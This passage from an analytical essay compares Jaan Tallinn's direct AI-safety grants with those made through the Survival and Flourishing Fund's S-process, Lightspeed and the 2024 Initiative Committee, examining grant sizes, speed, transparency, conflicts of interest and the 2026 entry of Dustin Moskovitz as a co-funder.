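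Correcting for such cases changes little. Without FLI's money, the first-round median is $352,000. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's detailed table for the second round, the grants Tallinn made through SFF alone have a median of $96,000. Lightspeed's 95 grants had a still lower median of $54,900.

The four known direct grants have a median of $1 million, but the median of all direct grants could be much lower, because only the ten largest entries in Tallinn's list are public. The known channels leave $3.6 million unexplained. If that money went out as 36 direct grants of $100,000, the median of all 40 direct grants would be $100,000, whereas four direct grants of $900,000 would bring the total to eight and the median to $950,000.

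It is fairer to look only at grants above $909,000, the smallest of the ten, because there the list is complete for both channels.

| Tallinn's 2023 grants above $909,000 | Direct | Through SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 5 |
| Smallest | $1,000,000 | $1,159,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $1,327,000 |
| Mean | $1,450,000 | $1,461,000 |
| Largest | $2,800,000 | $1,846,000 |

The means are almost identical, but three of the four direct grants were smaller than any of the five SFF grants. The fourth, $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, was much larger. SFF's assessors also recommended larger grants than Tallinn's own payments suggest, because FLI shared the cost of some of them. Eight first-round recommendations exceeded $909,000, with a median of $1.28 million. No second-round recommendation exceeded $909,000, and Lightspeed's largest grant was $493,000. A recipient that needed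 a million dollars could therefore get it from the S-process in the first half of the year, but probably not in the second.

### Who decided, how fast, and for whom

| | SFF's S-process | Lightspeed | Direct grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Six assessors per round, with final adjustments by the funders | Five evaluators | Tallinn, as far as is known |
| Who could apply | Charities and sponsored projects; companies from the second round | Organisations and individuals | No known application route |
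| Speed | About four months from deadline to planned payment; advances came sooner | 14 or 60 days to a planned answer | Unknown |
| What the public can see | Method, amounts, purposes and some assessors' names | Method, amounts and short project titles | Amount, recipient and purpose |

The S-process figure for speed comes from the first round. SFF set a deadline of 30 January and planned to distribute the money by the end of May, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applicants who wanted an advance had to apply a week earlier, and each speculation grantor could give them at most $200,000.

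The S-process was closer to Tallinn's own judgment than the first row of the table suggests. Besides weighting the assessors and adjusting the final amounts, he could talk to them outside the process as much as he wanted. Unlike a direct grant, though, an SFF grant normally needed at least one other person to value it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) disclosed more about its method than about its reasons. Three of the six first-round assessors, Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed to be named. The results list amounts and purposes, mostly "General Support", but don't explain why the assessors liked a particular applicant. Assessors may publish their own inputs, so SFF's reasoning can become public if one of them does, whereas only Tallinn could explain the reasons for a direct grant.

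The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since published more detail about its recommendations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down every recommendation by the group of assessors behind it. For example, a panel of three people accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Nothing comparable exists for the 2023 direct grants.

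### What a donor gains by deciding alone

Speed is the most obvious advantage of direct giving, and the grant to Meridian Prime is probably an example. If the money was for the AI Safety Fund, as seems very likely, Tallinn had to act around the fund's launch in October 2023. That date fit badly with SFF's schedule. SFF had planned to distribute its second-round money by the end of September, and the assessors for its next round worked in the second half of 2024. Under the first round's cap, a $1 million advance would have required five speculation grantors.

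The same argument is weaker for the Tegmark group, which was already under consideration in the second round when Tallinn paid, so he saved it at most a few months of waiting. There is no sign of a deadline for either of the cooperative AI grants.

Size also matters, mainly because applicants in the S-process compete for the same money. Excluding Lightspeed's share, the second round recommended $9.16 million in grants. A $2.8 million grant to the Cooperative AI Foundation would have taken 31 percent of that, and the assessors would have had to value the last dollar given to the foundation more highly than an additional dollar for dozens of smaller applicants. A donor who wants to fund several years of work can give additional money directly without reducing other applicants' grants.

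Some good recipients never apply. A professor may not know that SFF exists, and an established institution may not want to write an application for a donor it has never met. Direct giving lets the donor approach them. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in 2023, because SFF's results omit both organisations that never applied and those that applied and received nothing.

Tallinn has described the drawback himself. When a reader remarked that SFF's evaluators had sometimes been unable to make grants they wanted to make, he replied that the remark made less sense for the S-process than for traditional "chunky and discretionary" philanthropy. A conventional donor tends to approve or reject a whole grant. The S-process adds up marginal value functions, so it has no hard cutoff, and a smaller budget mostly makes many grants a little smaller. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025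 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget for other donors to use.

By that description, his direct grants were chunky. The Tegmark group is the only recipient for which both methods produced a figure, and Tallinn's $1 million was about four and a half times the S-process figure of $223,000. The assessors thought the other $777,000 would have done more good elsewhere in the round. That doesn't make the larger grant a mistake, because the S-process figure depends on how much money is available, and a round with more money would have gone further down every curve. But if Tallinn had reasons to value the group more highly than the assessors did, he hasn't published them.

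### Did he favour people he knew?

Habryka's complaint that lone donors mostly find opportunities among people they know applies most clearly to the MIT grant, since Tallinn and Max Tegmark co-founded FLI. It is the only one of the four direct grants with a documented personal tie of this kind, and it accounts for $1 million of the $5.8 million.

Some SFF grants also had ties to Tallinn or his circle. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, which received $909,000 of his money through SFF and Lightspeed in the second 2023 round. In 2021 SFF recommended $898,000 for the research of Andrew Critch, who had established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process. On this evidence, such ties don't distinguish the direct grants from the others.

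SFF adds a second opinion, and its assessors' opinions of the Center for AI Safety varied a good deal. The first 2023 round recommended only $22,000 for the center, and the second recommended $893,000. The first figure would be hard to explain if the assessors had simply been deferring to Tallinn's seat on the center's board. Still, they knew he was the main funder, and he made the final decision on his own money. The assessors also came from the same small field as the applicants. Omohundro, for example, wrote a paper with Tegmark in the year he was an assessor, although Tegmark's group received its recommendation in the round that Omohundro did not assess.

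A conflict-of-interest rule would help here, but SFF set out none when it announced the first-round results. Assessors who disagreed with a grant could have it publicly marked with an asterisk, but none did so in either 2023 round. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio despite two asterisks.

The 2025 figures are also weak evidence that assessors recuse themselves in practice. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were on the main panel of six. That panel accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation, and nearly all the rest came from the panel that neither of them sat on. Recusal would explain this, but so would a lack of enthusiasm for MIRI among the main panel's other members.

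Direct grants had no equivalent of any of this. Tallinn is well connected, so he seems likely to have asked people he trusted for advice, but outsiders can't tell whether he did, whom he asked, or whether anyone objected.

### The Initiative Committee

In 2024 Tallinn's discretionary giving gained a committee, some of whose members are anonymous. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, it consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or reject a proposed grant. Tallinn and Critch wrote its priorities with input from others. The committee doesn't take applications. It approaches people and groups itself, sometimes with a project it wants them to carry out, and describes its email address as unresponsive by default.

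This partly answers the case against discretion, because several people now discuss a grant before Tallinn pays for it, and SFF publishes the results. But SFF doesn't name the voters or explain how many votes a grant needs and whether Tallinn could go ahead without them. Outsiders learn much less about who was responsible for a grant than they do under the S-process.

The committee's 28 listed grants for 2024 add up to $16,611,000. The list includes two identical rows of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros to build prototypes of "flexHEGs", hardware on AI chips that could enforce limits on their use. These could be two equal payments or a clerical error, in which case the total is $16,511,000. Either total is almost three times the sum of the four direct grants known from 2023.

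The median committee grant was $400,000, compared with $164,500 in SFF's main S-process round that year. The medians can be compared fairly here because both lists include small grants. The committee's largest grant was $4 million for AI safety work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. It made up about a quarter of the committee's money and is bigger than any single donor's grant in SFF's S-process lists from 2019 to 2026.

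Some of the money went to unexpected recipients for an AI safety funding round. The Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app, received $1 million, and the statistics website Our World in Data received $300,000. Yet seven of the committee's recipients, including Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety, were also recommended for funding in the main S-process round that year. Together, the seven received $6.1 million from the committee, more than a third of its total. For them, the committee was a second source of money from the same donor rather than a way to reach people who never apply.

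Direct giving also went to one of SFF's assessors. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz received $200,000 from the committee as an "unconditional gift" in 2024, the same year he was an S-process assessor. The gift may not have influenced his judgment, but it is relevant to anyone checking SFF's claim that its assessors are independent.

Did the committee replace direct giving? SFF announced only that it would work "in parallel" with the S-process, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. That settles its relation to SFF's rounds, not to grants Tallinn makes by himself. The totals leave room for both:

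| Tallinn's 2024 grants | $ million |
|---|---|
| Endpoint grants he reported | 51.0 |
| Less main S-process round | −19.9 |
| Less his share of a separate flexHEG round | −2.7 |
| Less Initiative Committee, without the repeated row | −16.5 |
| **Remainder** | **11.9** |

Advances and late payments could account for some of the $11.9 million, so it isn't an estimate of direct giving. But it means that nobody can conclude from SFF's lists that direct giving had stopped. Tallinn also reported more than $4 million of new grants in the first quarter of 2025, before that year's S-process round, though speculation grants may explain those too.

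The committee probably took over much of Tallinn's direct giving, given the round sums and the absence of applications, though he could still act alone. SFF lists no committee grants after 2024, although it still describes how it processes them. Tallinn has meanwhile found other ways to commit money outside the S-process. According to SFF, its sister company is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting security inspections between leading AI laboratories, and Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it.

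### A second large donor in 2026

The S-process has grown much faster than the visible part of Tallinn's discretionary giving. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined as a funder, and SFF expected its main round to distribute $63.64 million, up from an earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. About $34.1 million of the listed amounts are Tallinn's and $29.0 million are Moskovitz's. Tallinn's share includes $9.0 million of matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

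The round was no quicker than those of 2023. Applications closed on 22 April, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its recommendations in September. But a second donor makes recipients less dependent on Tallinn's opinion of them. Lightcone received $1.73 million in the first 2023 round, all of it from Tallinn. In this round, it was to receive $3.01 million from Moskovitz and at most $671,000 from Tallinn.

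The 2026 round also came closer to Tallinn's stated top priority than his known direct grants had. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, received $20,000 through Lightspeed in 2023. In 2026, the S-process recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI's global organisation, and another $480,000 from Moskovitz.
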